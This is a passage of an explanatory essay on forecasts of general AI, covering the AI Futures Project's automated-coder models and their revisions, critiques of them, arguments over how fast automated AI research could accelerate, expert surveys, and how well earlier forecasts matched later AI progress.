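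Kokotajlo changed the model's result the least. He narrowed the spread slightly because the three methods agreed, and he moved the date one month earlier based on a comparison with the scenario *AI 2027*. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated how fast various measures of AI progress had moved relative to the scenario. Their overall estimate in February was about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later data raised it to about 75%. At 75%, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028.

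Lifland moved the date later, mainly to allow for undiscovered errors. Lifland made the same kind of adjustment to the group's 2025 model, which gave December 2028 for the superhuman coder. Lifland chose 2030 instead, and now thinks that date looks more accurate. The adjustment is smaller this time because the group has tested the new model more thoroughly. Lifland also worries about training data. The model treats progress in data as proportional to progress in algorithms, but companies may struggle to produce enough good data, particularly where they can't rely on AI to generate it.

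Halstead saw reasons to adjust the model's forecast in both directions. AI's research taste seemed to be improving quickly, and Halstead expected more investment in computing power than the model assumed. But AI's technical skill could improve faster than its judgement and its reliability in doing what people want. Engineers would then have to keep checking its work, and uplift would grow more slowly. Halstead also allowed for unknown problems, and gave an early date a lower probability than the model did.

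### Are the three methods independent?

With Kokotajlo's inputs, all three methods gave nearly the same date. He was struck that they had done so "independently", and took this as a reason to be somewhat more confident.

The three methods are only partly independent. They use separate trends in METR's tests, engineers' estimates of their own speed, and sales, which could have given very different dates. But each method also needs a guess about the level that corresponds to an automated coder, and Kokotajlo made all three guesses. Someone who already expects automation around 2028 may find a one-year horizon, a 20x uplift and a certain revenue plausible because of that expectation.

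The authors acknowledge that they may have chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views. They tried not to look at the results first, although Lifland saw the simplified uplift model's results before setting the uplift inputs. Even without seeing the results, an experienced forecaster can often tell roughly what date a set of inputs will give, so the problem remains.

The three methods also share most of the model. They set the required capability differently, but all use the same projections of computing power, staff and AI's contribution to research. If computing power grows more slowly than the group expects, all three dates will be too early, so agreement between them isn't evidence that the projections are right.

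A better test would be to have different people set the required horizon, uplift and revenue without knowing each other's answers. Until someone does that, the agreement mainly shows that Kokotajlo's views are consistent with one another.

### titotal's critique

The most detailed criticism of the group's work concerns its earlier model, published with *AI 2027*. In June 2025, a physicist who writes as titotal argued that the model lacked both a strong theoretical basis and enough supporting data, and that people shouldn't base important decisions on it.

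titotal's main target was the superexponential curve. Because the time to an infinite horizon is *T* / (1 − *d*), the present horizon doesn't affect it at all. The curve would reach infinity on the same date if today's AI could manage only 15-nanosecond tasks instead of 15-minute ones.

The *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* argues that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also change the doubling time, because on a superexponential trend a much less capable AI would be at an earlier, slower part of the curve. This is a fair answer to the nanosecond example, but the date still depends heavily on *d*, which is based largely on intuition.

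titotal also showed that very different curves fit the past data about equally well and then diverge widely. The authors agreed. They defended giving substantial weight to superexponential growth, but conceded that their original case for it was underdeveloped and that one of their arguments was wrong. They now think that the 45% weight they gave it was too low.

Another objection was that the model didn't reproduce past time horizons when titotal ran it backwards. The forecasters traced this largely to a bug in how it calculated the speedup from AI's help with research. After they fixed the bug, the superexponential version matched the past much better, but the exponential version matched it worse. They admitted that the good match was luck, because they hadn't run this test before publishing the model.

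Fixing that bug alone moved the median date for the superhuman coder about nine months later. Combined with a few smaller changes and corrections prompted by another critic, Peter Johnson, the fix moved the median in the time horizon version from August 2027 to November 2029, using Lifland's inputs. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

The authors called a shift of this size normal in a young field and argued that the only alternative to an imperfect model is intuition. Lifland gave the example of someone deciding whether to go to law school, who has to assume something about when AI will change the profession, even if only by ignoring the question.

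That is a good reason to build models, but not to trust a particular date. The corrections moved the median by 27 months, roughly the gap between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians in August 2026. The newer model is better tested, but it still depends on the same kinds of judgement.

### The November surprise

Less than three months after the August forecasts, new evidence suggested that their dates were too late. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) used METR's October assessment of Anthropic and estimated that AI was already making the company's overall progress 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. The August model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November, even with Kokotajlo's inputs, which produced the earliest dates.

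Everyone in the group now expects an AI in 2027 that could replace human AI researchers, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. Such an AI would also have to handle coding, so Lifland's and Halstead's August medians for the automated coder no longer reflect their views. The group published the update quickly, warned that it might contain errors, and couldn't say with confidence why its model had been wrong.

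The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), agrees that the dates should move earlier but puts the chance of such an AI in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also argues that forecasters should have revised their dates months before, because the AI companies were already describing rapid progress.

How badly the August model failed depends on a single METR assessment with a wide margin of error. The low end of METR's range would be much easier to reconcile with the model. But METR's best estimate was far outside what the forecasters had expected, which suggests that their August ranges were too narrow at the early end.

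## How would automated coding lead to general AI?

An automated coder would write every program an AI company needed, but someone would still have to decide which programs were worth writing. Many of these programs are experiments. A researcher with an idea for training AI more cheaply tests it on a small model and, if the results look good, on larger ones. Many ideas fail, so progress depends heavily on research taste, or judgement about which experiments to run.

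### From coder to researcher

The AI Futures Project divides the route to general AI into three stages. In the first, AI takes over coding. In the second, its research taste matches the best human researcher's, and the company no longer needs people to do AI research. In the third, AI improves itself until it reaches TED-AI, the group's version of general AI, and perhaps superintelligence. At virtually all cognitive tasks, a superintelligent AI would be twice as far ahead of the best people as they are ahead of the median professional.

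Faster coding soon stops helping if a company has too few chips. If a researcher spends two days programming an experiment and the chips take five days to run it, instant coding cuts the total from seven days to five. AI could write a hundred more experiments in the meantime, but they would have to wait for the same chips.

A researcher with better taste learns more from each experiment. Lifland estimates that an experiment chosen by the best researcher is worth about four times as much as one chosen by the median researcher. The length of the second stage therefore depends on how good AI's taste is when the automated coder arrives and how quickly that taste improves. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that Lifland had raised his estimates of the best researchers' advantage and of how quickly AI's taste improves, each by just under a tenth, because of new research on taste by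 P-Zero.

### Would progress keep accelerating?

Better AI does better research, which produces better AI. This loop speeds up only if each generation's extra research ability outweighs the growing difficulty of finding the next improvement.

To see which effect is stronger, the AI Futures Project looked at what would happen after AI took over all the research if its taste kept improving but its computing power stayed fixed. In the median case from December 2025, each doubling of the research speedup took 20% longer than the one before. The doublings became shorter in 38% of simulations, and in 17% they shortened at least as fast as in the model behind *AI 2027*, where each took about 70% as long as the last.

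If the first doubling took six months, four doublings would take 32 months in the median case but only 15 months at the *AI 2027* rate. Takeoffs are faster in the full model because it also includes growth in computing power.

Chan and colleagues use a simpler formula, which economists developed to study innovation:

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1 − *β*) × *E*^*λ*

Here *A* is the quality of AI software and *E* is the amount of research labour. The exponent *λ* measures how much extra labour helps, and *β* measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Once AI does all the research, *E* grows in proportion to *A*. For example, if the software becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. The growth rate of *A* is then proportional to *A*^(*λ* − *β*). Progress therefore accelerates if *λ* is greater than *β*, meaning the ratio *r* = *λ*/*β* is above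 one.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated *r* from the history of three areas of AI research and got central values between 1.2 and 1.9. Averaging their results gives a *λ* of 1.40 and a *β* of 1.01, which means each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times as fast as today after about 17 months.

That result depends on the small difference between *λ* and *β*, both of which are uncertain. If *λ* exceeded *β* by only 0.1, the same tenfold acceleration would take about five years. Two of the three 90% ranges for *r* also include values below one, at which progress would slow. The estimates may be too high because they come from years when computing power was growing rapidly, so some gains counted as software progress may have come from more chips. They may instead be too low, since most leave out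 improvements made after a model's initial training.

The formula leaves out limits on computing power and data, which is one reason it gives a more explosive result than the AI Futures Project's median case.

### What could slow it down

Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to run the equivalent of about 20 million AI researchers, give or take a factor of ten. They divided the about ten trillion tokens (fragments of text) the company can generate each day by the 500,000 or so a model uses to do up to a day's research. The estimate assumes that an AI as good as an expert would need no more computing power to run than today's models. The AI researchers would still have to share the company's chips for their experiments.

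How much that matters depends on whether small experiments can show what will work in large models. If experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited evidence suggests that software alone can't produce an explosion. More efficient algorithms wouldn't solve this by themselves, because they reduce the compute needed for both experiments and the largest training runs by the same proportion.

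Companies already try to learn as much as possible from small models. In an August 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Ryan Greenblatt said that several very large training runs had gone badly, including the one for OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Training smaller models more often gives researchers more chances to find mistakes. He thinks decisions about large experiments are the hardest part of AI research to check automatically, because a company can run only a few of them.

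Retraining also takes time. A better training method has no effect until a company trains a model with it, and the largest runs can take three months or more. A company that trained each generation from scratch, one after another, could produce only about four a year, however good its researchers were. When the AI Futures Project added training runs to its forecasting model in August, the predicted takeoff became somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs became less likely. Companies could avoid some of the delay by repeatedly improving the same model after its initial training, but nobody knows how much they can improve a model this way.

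Halstead adjusted the model's results by setting a six-month minimum for the transition from automated coder to TED-AI in a quarter of the simulations, to account for other steps that have to happen in sequence. Halstead also capped the transition at two, five or ten years in many simulations, because the model leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips.

Training data could run short too. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028, internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and coding, AI can generate its own training data by attempting problems and checking the answers. It can do this for much of AI research as well, but in biology it may have to wait for slow and expensive laboratory tests.

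Greenblatt and Patel disagreed about how much AI still depends on human experts. Patel attributed much of AI's coding skill to exercises and examples created by experts, and pointed to a report that Google was paying nearly $2 billion for Mechanize, which Patel presented as a source of such data. Greenblatt replied that AI companies spend perhaps 10 to 20 times as much on computing power as on data, and that exercises had improved mainly because companies had learned which ones to build and used AI to build them. Patel countered that the economy would stop without oil, even though oil accounts for only about 1.5% of it. The amount companies spend on data doesn't show how much AI depends on experts. Training a model with current methods and very little expert data would be a better test.

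People are another bottleneck, at least for now. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) cites an Anthropic report that about 80% of Claude's session time is spent waiting for human input. Competition gives companies a reason to hand AI the decisions that people still make, perhaps before it is good at making them.

### The case for a fast transition

Greenblatt expects AI that matches the best human AI researchers to produce four or five years of progress in a single year. He estimates that five years of progress is roughly the difference between GPT-3, released in 2020, and Claude Mythos 5. But Mythos 5 used about a thousand times as much training computation as GPT-3, and in a software-only explosion, better algorithms would have to produce the same gains without a similar increase in computation.

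Greenblatt estimates that a model trained today with as much computation as GPT-3 would be somewhat better than GPT-4, which was among the best models about three years ago. So better algorithms improve AI even without more chips, but more slowly than better algorithms and more chips do together. He calculates that researchers would need to make about eight years' worth of algorithmic progress in one year to achieve five years' worth of overall AI progress.

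He thinks this is possible because AI research is unusually easy to practise. A company can have AI train thousands of small models and reward it when they learn faster, or plant a bug in a training program and reward the AI for finding it. A researcher who wants to double training speed can also see when the work is halfway done, while a mathematician may have no idea how close a proof is. Improvements in AI also tend to add up, so many small ones can replace a major breakthrough.

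His median is 2030 or 2031 for the full automation of AI research and about 2033 for AI that beats people at every job, yet he expects the second to follow the first within about a year. These estimates are compatible because the median gap between two events can be shorter than the gap between their median dates. If the second step takes one year in 60% of cases and ten years in the other 40%, the median gap is one year, but the slow cases push the median date for the second step to more than a year after the median date for the first.

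Ajeya Cotra, who writes the blog Planned Obsolescence, also expects the final step to be short. Her intermediate milestone is parity, the point at which removing the AIs would slow AI research more than removing all the people. She thinks AI could reach parity within a few years. She expects people to become a hindrance to the research within another year, as they now are to the best chess programs.

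The research group Forethought makes a broader argument in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). The world's research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while AI's total cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times as fast as total human cognitive labour. Once AI contributes as much as people do, total research effort should therefore grow far faster. Forethought expects this to produce a century of technological progress in under a decade. The argument allows for growth in computing power, so it doesn't require software to improve itself on a fixed set of chips. But it assumes that AI can replace human researchers, which is the step in dispute here. Forethought expects much slower gains in fields that need slow or costly experiments, such as drug development.

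### Erdil's case for a slow one

In November 2026 Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, debated Kokotajlo on Patel's podcast. Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that would produce AI better than any human expert, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50% (Patel, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, 2026). Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, well before the date he had in mind in 2025, when the Dwarkesh Podcast titled part of an interview with him and Tamay Besiroglu "AGI will take another 3 decades".

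Erdil and Kokotajlo mainly disagree over whether AI can keep improving quickly with fixed computing power and little new real-world data. For an intelligence explosion, AI would have to keep finding more efficient ways to use the same resources until it had improved by many orders of magnitude. Erdil doesn't think the evidence justifies much confidence in that. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that companies will fully automate AI research in 2027, and expects the weaknesses of today's AI to disappear fairly quickly after that.

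Economic evidence partly supports Erdil. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* describes work by Garicano and Imas, who find that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last and that new ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. On the other side, METR's assessment of Anthropic is strong evidence that the loop has started, but the company's computing power grew throughout, so the assessment doesn't show how much AI could improve without more chips.

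Erdil is right that this evidence is thin, but general AI could still arrive well before 2040 without a software-only explosion. If AI only doubled the pace of research while computing power kept growing, ten years of progress would take five. Lifland's version of the December 2025 model gave a 43% chance of going from the automated coder to superintelligence in under three years. He raised that to 60%, largely because AI could also speed up chip production and the wider economy.

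Although the debaters gave different dates, they agreed that the gap between their probabilities wasn't huge and that society needs a plan in either case. Erdil also expects AI to be able to beat any video game on the Steam store in 2027.

### Does skill at coding and mathematics carry over?

Automating AI research would not be enough for general AI if the resulting systems were good only at work a computer can check. AI's abilities are still uneven. TheZvi's November newsletter, *AI #196*, reports both that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis and that AI remains "remarkably bad" at writing.

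Greenblatt argues that AI skills carry over to other kinds of work, though imperfectly. He finds it hard to name a kind of cognitive work, even one whose results are hard to check, in which AI hasn't improved greatly since GPT-4. He also thinks companies train models on tasks that differ a lot from the work people later give them, so the models must be applying some of what they learn to new situations. This suggests that AI will keep improving in other fields, but not necessarily that it will reach expert level.

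Learning on the job is a harder test. Greenblatt estimates that AI can understand a large program in an hour about as well as a person could in a few weeks, but not as well as someone who has worked on it for two years. In 2024 or early 2025, AI could match only about a day of human study. He thinks companies could extend this ability by training AI in many unfamiliar settings where it has to work out what is going on. An AI trained this way could start work at the chipmaker TSMC without specialist knowledge and learn to be a good engineer.

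The podcaster Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030, agrees that today's models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less useful in real jobs. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he rejects the idea that GPT-6 could already automate all white-collar work. Kokotajlo also thinks learning from experience and learning from less data are plausible weak points. But he doubts that AI needs to match people at either before it can speed up AI research, which could then solve both problems.

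In the interview with Greenblatt, Patel raised the more difficult problem that an AI designing its successor has to know whether the successor is better. It can measure this quickly for coding, but an hour-long test can't capture a year of running a company or negotiating a trade deal. Successive systems could therefore improve rapidly on every available test without becoming much better at such work.

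Greenblatt suggests trying new models on unfamiliar real-world tasks for a few days and using the results to predict how they would do over longer periods. That would catch some failures, but good results in the first week are only weak evidence that a business strategy will succeed over three years. He also argues that AI could transform the world without mastering politics or business if it were good enough at research and engineering, including the design of chips, factories and robots. Such an AI might still not count as general AI.

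## When is general AI expected, and how far have the dates moved?

Forecasts for general AI current in late 2026 range from 2027 to the end of the century. Most people and groups who have made more than one forecast now give an earlier date than they did at first. Forecasters still differ by decades, partly because they disagree about AI and partly because they define general AI differently.

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It ran the latest round in December 2024 but didn't publish the results until September 2026, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) on the Hungarian news site Portfolio. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) and compares the experts' answers with those of superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. The dates for the prediction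 website Metaculus come from Longterm Wiki, a secondary source. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, lists his personal forecasts in *My AI Opinions* on Astral Codex Ten.

| Source | What has to happen | Earlier median | Latest median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2061 (2016), 2059 (2022), 2047 (2023) | 2042 (December 2024) |
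| AI Impacts survey | Machines could take over every occupation | 2164 (2022), 2116 (2023) | 2098 (December 2024) |
| LEAP experts | Most of the panel agrees that a commercial system outperforms strong professionals at non-physical work | Not asked | 2050, if it happens before 2100 (spring 2026) |
| LEAP superforecasters | The same | Not asked | 2047, on the same condition (spring 2026) |
| Metaculus | Depends on the question | About 2070 (2020) | 2031 |
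| Scott Alexander | AI can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | – | 2034 |
| Dwarkesh Patel | AI matches the best experts in every field | Most of a decade away, or more (early 2026) | By 2030 (November 2026) |
| Lifland and colleagues | TED-AI | – | 35–65% chance before 2028 (November 2026) |

The Metaculus dates are the least reliable in the table. The site has several questions about general AI, and their medians change from day to day.

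### Surveys of AI researchers

In 2016, the researchers' pooled forecast was that machines would be able to outperform people at every task in 45 years. By the end of 2024, the forecast had fallen to 18 years, which moved the expected date from about 2061 to about 2042.

The largest change came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. ChatGPT's release in between is a likely reason, but AI Impacts also invited a broader group, going from authors at two machine-learning conferences in 2022 to authors at six conferences and journals in 2023. The 2024 survey drew on the same six, so its five-year shift is better evidence that opinions had changed.

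Only about 10% of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2024 replied, and it analysed 1,580 responses. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts uses to find people, and this could make the survey's dates later. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the companies. Company researchers see unreleased models, but they also have more reason to believe in their own work.

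The wording of the question still affects the forecast more than the year of the survey does. In 2024 the forecast date for every occupation was 56 years later than the date for every task. The date for tasks had moved by only 19 years since 2016. The gap has narrowed from 105 years in 2022, but AI Impacts doesn't know why it is so large.

A looser definition gives much earlier dates. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers about a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its training. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% thought such a system already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. In total, about two thirds thought it already existed or expected it by 2031.

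That poll is small, and it took place almost two years after AI Impacts' latest survey, so some of the difference reflects progress in between. But the definition must explain much of it, since hardly anyone could believe that machines already beat people at every task, including physical ones such as plumbing.

Comparisons with older surveys have the same problem. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported that experts gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving by 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. The survey asked about machines that could do most professions as well as a typical person, which is much easier than beating people at every task, the target in AI Impacts' surveys. The later dates in AI Impacts' first survey, conducted a few years afterward, therefore don't by themselves show that expert opinion had moved later. AI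 Impacts' date for the harder target has now reached the early end of Müller and Bostrom's 2040–2050 range.

Publications also continue to cite old survey dates. In November 2026, ViveUSA's *¿Cuándo la IA superará a los humanos?* still presented 2047 as the year researchers expect, an answer they gave in October 2023. The newer date, 2042, is also an outdated guide to current opinion, since AI Impacts collected it three months before METR reported that the best model had a time horizon of about an hour.

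### What LEAP's 2050 means

LEAP's median of 2050 assumes that general AI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Without that assumption, the chance of general AI reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (50% divided by 80%). In the Forecasting Research Institute's results, the conditional chance is 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065, so it reaches 62.5% in about 2057. That date is approximate because it combines the medians of two separate questions.

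The experts also disagree a great deal. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that, across all LEAP's questions, about half the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

Earlier LEAP surveys did not include this question. The closest earlier figure for superforecasters is from a 2022 tournament run by the same institute, which asked when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that general AI existed. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance by 2030 and 20.5% by 2050, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*. Their 2026 LEAP answers imply about 40% by 2047. The two questions have different judges, but a doubling is too large for that alone to explain.

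LEAP repeated a question about AI's overall impact by 2040, using a ten-level scale. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Over nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89.

The panel answered these questions between 20 April and 11 May 2026, and some of its short-term forecasts were soon out of date. The median expert expected the longest 80% time horizon to be 3.4 hours at the end of the year. On 8 May, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's 80% time horizon at 3 hours 6 minutes. The experts' median date for reaching eight hours was 2030, and the superforecasters' was 2028. At the doubling time METR reported in November, going from three hours to eight would take about five months.

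### Two individual forecasts

Alexander's median date for general AI is 2034, with a 25% chance by 2027 and a 75% chance by 2045. He thinks AI is in one sense already clever enough for most knowledge work, but is still easily confused and poor at acting on its own. His main reason for expecting general AI sooner is that AI might speed up its own development, which he calls one of the biggest gaps in his understanding.

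He also gives a 25% chance that AI would be doing half of knowledge-work jobs within three years of general AI arriving, and a 50% chance that it would be within ten. If he is right, employment figures could look fairly normal for years after general AI exists.

Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* on 13 November 2026 that he had changed his mind and now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. A major reason was AI's rapid progress in mathematics. That progress supports his forecast for AI research better than his forecast for fields where results take years to judge.

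### How the AI Futures Project's dates moved

The AI Futures Project has revised its dates in both directions. When it published *AI 2027* in April 2025, Kokotajlo's most likely year for an intelligence explosion was 2027. His median had moved from 2027 to 2028 since the project began, Alexander wrote in *Introducing AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten. The other authors had later medians. Alexander suggested reading the scenario as roughly the 80th percentile for speed, with slower progress in about four cases out of five.

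Most of the group's later revisions concern coding, but its dates for general AI depend heavily on when AI automates coding.

| Revision | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion (Kokotajlo), superhuman coder (Lifland) | 2028 | 2030 | First forecast |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | 2032 | New model |
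| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster progress, lower requirement |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | New forecasting methods |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 | METR's assessment of Anthropic |

The AI Futures Project's December 2025 dates were later mainly because it had changed its model, not because AI progress had slowed. The new model put full coding automation three to five years later than the old one. The group attributed much of the difference to a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding. Switching to the easier automated coder milestone would by itself have made the dates earlier.

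In April 2026 the AI Futures Project's medians for TED-AI moved about a year and a half earlier, mostly because of new evidence. Newly tested models had kept to the faster trend in time horizons, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. The medians also moved because METR had switched to a new set of tasks and because Kokotajlo, impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, lowered the time horizon he requires for an automated coder.

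The August revision, which added coding uplift and revenue to the model, was small. A reader pointed out that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts were no closer together than before. The authors agreed that this was worrying, given that the two had been looking at the same evidence for years.

In November, METR's assessment of Anthropic led both to settle on 2027 for the superhuman AI researcher, an AI that could replace human AI researchers. Lifland and colleagues estimated the date in several ways. When they kept only the simulations that matched the acceleration METR had found, their full model gave a median of February 2027. Extrapolating AI's research taste gave July or September 2027, and Anthropic's figures on how much of its work is automated pointed to late 2027. Staff members' estimates of their own productivity pointed to mid-2028.

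These methods support each other less than they seem to, because they rely heavily on data from Anthropic and several use the same METR estimate. The many other people in AI safety who brought their dates forward that month also add less support than they seem to. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes them as a small world and names METR's report as the most influential new evidence. Forecasts revised in response to the same report are not independent evidence. A sceptic quoted in the article thought the report was "missing too much", and Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, agreed that the debate needs far more concrete evidence.

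Zvi Mowshowitz is less confident about 2027. He would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher existed by the end of 2028, even without a slowdown.

The group moved its dates earlier in April and August 2026, and again in November. Some news items that autumn still presented the delay that newspapers had reported in January as the group's current view. The group now expects AI to be able to replace human AI researchers by an earlier date than the one it gave in December 2025 for automating coding alone.

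The forecasting company FutureSearch, which helped write the timelines forecast for *AI 2027*, predicted from the start that superhuman coders would take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters thought. FutureSearch (2025) defended this view in October 2025, quoting the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who described the bottleneck for coding agents as "Actually making it work." The AI Futures Project's December revision moved towards FutureSearch's position, but its later revisions moved away again.

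### How well did earlier forecasts do?

Nobody can score forecasts of general AI yet, but many of the people who made them also made short-term forecasts that can now be checked. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it.

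Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored the forecasts from a survey that the website AI Digest ran around the start of 2025. The 421 respondents were mostly early in their careers, and half expected machines to beat people at every task by 2030.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 40% at end of 2025 (AI Digest survey) | 40.7% |
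| FrontierMath | 32% at end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, difficult programming problems | 23% at end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| SWE-bench Verified, real software problems | 88% at end of 2025 (AI Digest survey) | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking competition tasks | 62% at end of 2025 (AI Digest survey) | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion at end of 2025 (AI Digest survey) | $30.4 billion |
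| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion at end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company | $38 billion in September 2026 (*AI 2027*) | About $65 billion |

Todd had been more optimistic about FrontierMath than most LEAP forecasters, but AI nearly reached the score he expected for 2030 more than three years early. He gives two reasons for his mistake. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure between the old trend and the new one. He also thought in percentage points, although a rise from 2% to 4% can take as much progress as one from 10% to 20%.

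The revenue forecasts were too low because many of the AI Digest respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, and it grew by a factor of 4.8. Todd may have assumed too much growth when he forecast that the leading companies' revenue would reach $225 billion in 2026.

The AI Digest respondents overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers and technology as the country's most important problem when only about 0.6% did. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now.

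### Were the company leaders right?

Todd suggests that when an AI company's leader predicted something within six months, a reader should have expected it in six to 18 months. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) reports a worse record, with only one of the five prominent forecasts it had settled by September 2026 coming true. That forecast was that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. Three of the misses came from company leaders. Elon Musk predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman of OpenAI expected AI agents to join the workforce that year, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI to write 90% of code.

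The two verdicts differ partly because the Ledger counts a forecast as a miss even if it comes true soon after the deadline. Anthropic said Claude wrote more than 90% of its own code in September 2026, so Amodei's forecast was at most about a year late at his own company. Musk's forecast was much further off, and it was the only one of the three about something like general AI.

Five forecasts are too few to measure anyone's accuracy, and the Ledger selects the most attention-grabbing ones. But Todd is generous in calling the leaders only slightly too optimistic, because going from six months to 18 triples the wait. With the same proportional error, general AI forecast to arrive in two years could take six.

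### How accurate was AI 2027?

By August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that AI was progressing at 70% to 90% of the pace in its scenario, depending on which measures the project included and how it combined them. Its February estimate was about 65%. At 75%, AI would have made about 12 months of the scenario's progress in the first 16 months after publication.

The overall figure for pace combines measures that progressed at very different rates. Second Thoughts pointed out that, by the group's February estimate, coding uplift had made only 17% of the predicted progress. The overall figure of 65% relied mainly on other measures, such as benchmark scores and data centre construction. Revenue was at 80% of the prediction in February and later exceeded it.

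The August score also left out some old predictions, including those for benchmarks in mid-2025. Among the remaining measures, the prediction for public attention to AI had the largest error, but public attention probably has little effect on how fast the technology improves. Excluding that measure would raise the estimated pace.

The scenario's written predictions were mixed too. The group thought the section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", was very accurate. The scenario predicted that the best Chinese models would be about six months behind the leading American company, close to the measured gap of about seven months. But it also predicted that China would merge its AI projects into one national effort by mid-2026, which did not happen, and the group doubted that the leading companies had reached the predicted level of security.

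Three months later, Lifland and colleagues concluded from METR's assessment that AI's speedup of research was five months ahead of the scenario. The measure that had been furthest behind in February therefore seemed to be ahead by November. Research may have sped up that much, but some of the change probably reflects how hard the speedup was to measure in February.

### The surprise in mathematics

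The largest error was in mathematics. Todd reports that researchers in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a long-standing open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. These are seven famous questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. Levent Alpöge and Claude proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026, less than two years after the survey.

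Other forecasters had also expected a longer wait. According to Murphy and colleagues, the median LEAP expert in 2025 gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help solve one, by 2040. Todd had given a 7% chance by the end of 2027. The forecast that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, made in July 2025 was much closer, though the AI critic Gary Marcus dismissed it as "pure fantasy".

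The researchers' date of 2054 also fits poorly with their answer that machines would beat people at every task by 2042. Both dates could be right, because people had not solved most of the Millennium problems, and an AI could be better than every mathematician and still fail to solve them. But machines that did all mathematics better and more cheaply than people would probably not need another 12 years to solve one of these problems. Researchers who give such answers probably don't have a detailed picture of how AI will reach general ability, so neither date deserves much weight.

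### Does general AI move forward by as much?

AI solved a Millennium problem 28 years before the median date researchers had forecast. That doesn't mean general AI will arrive 28 years sooner, because it can't arrive until AI has learned the last of the necessary skills.

Suppose a forecaster expects AI to master large software projects in 2032, mathematics in 2035 and learning a new job over many months in 2040. If AI masters mathematics in 2026 instead, general AI, which requires all three, is still due in 2040 unless learning on the job also arrives sooner. An AI that is good at mathematics might help by finding better ways to train other AIs. Its early success could also mean that the forecaster underestimated current training methods for all three abilities, in which case the other two dates should be earlier too.

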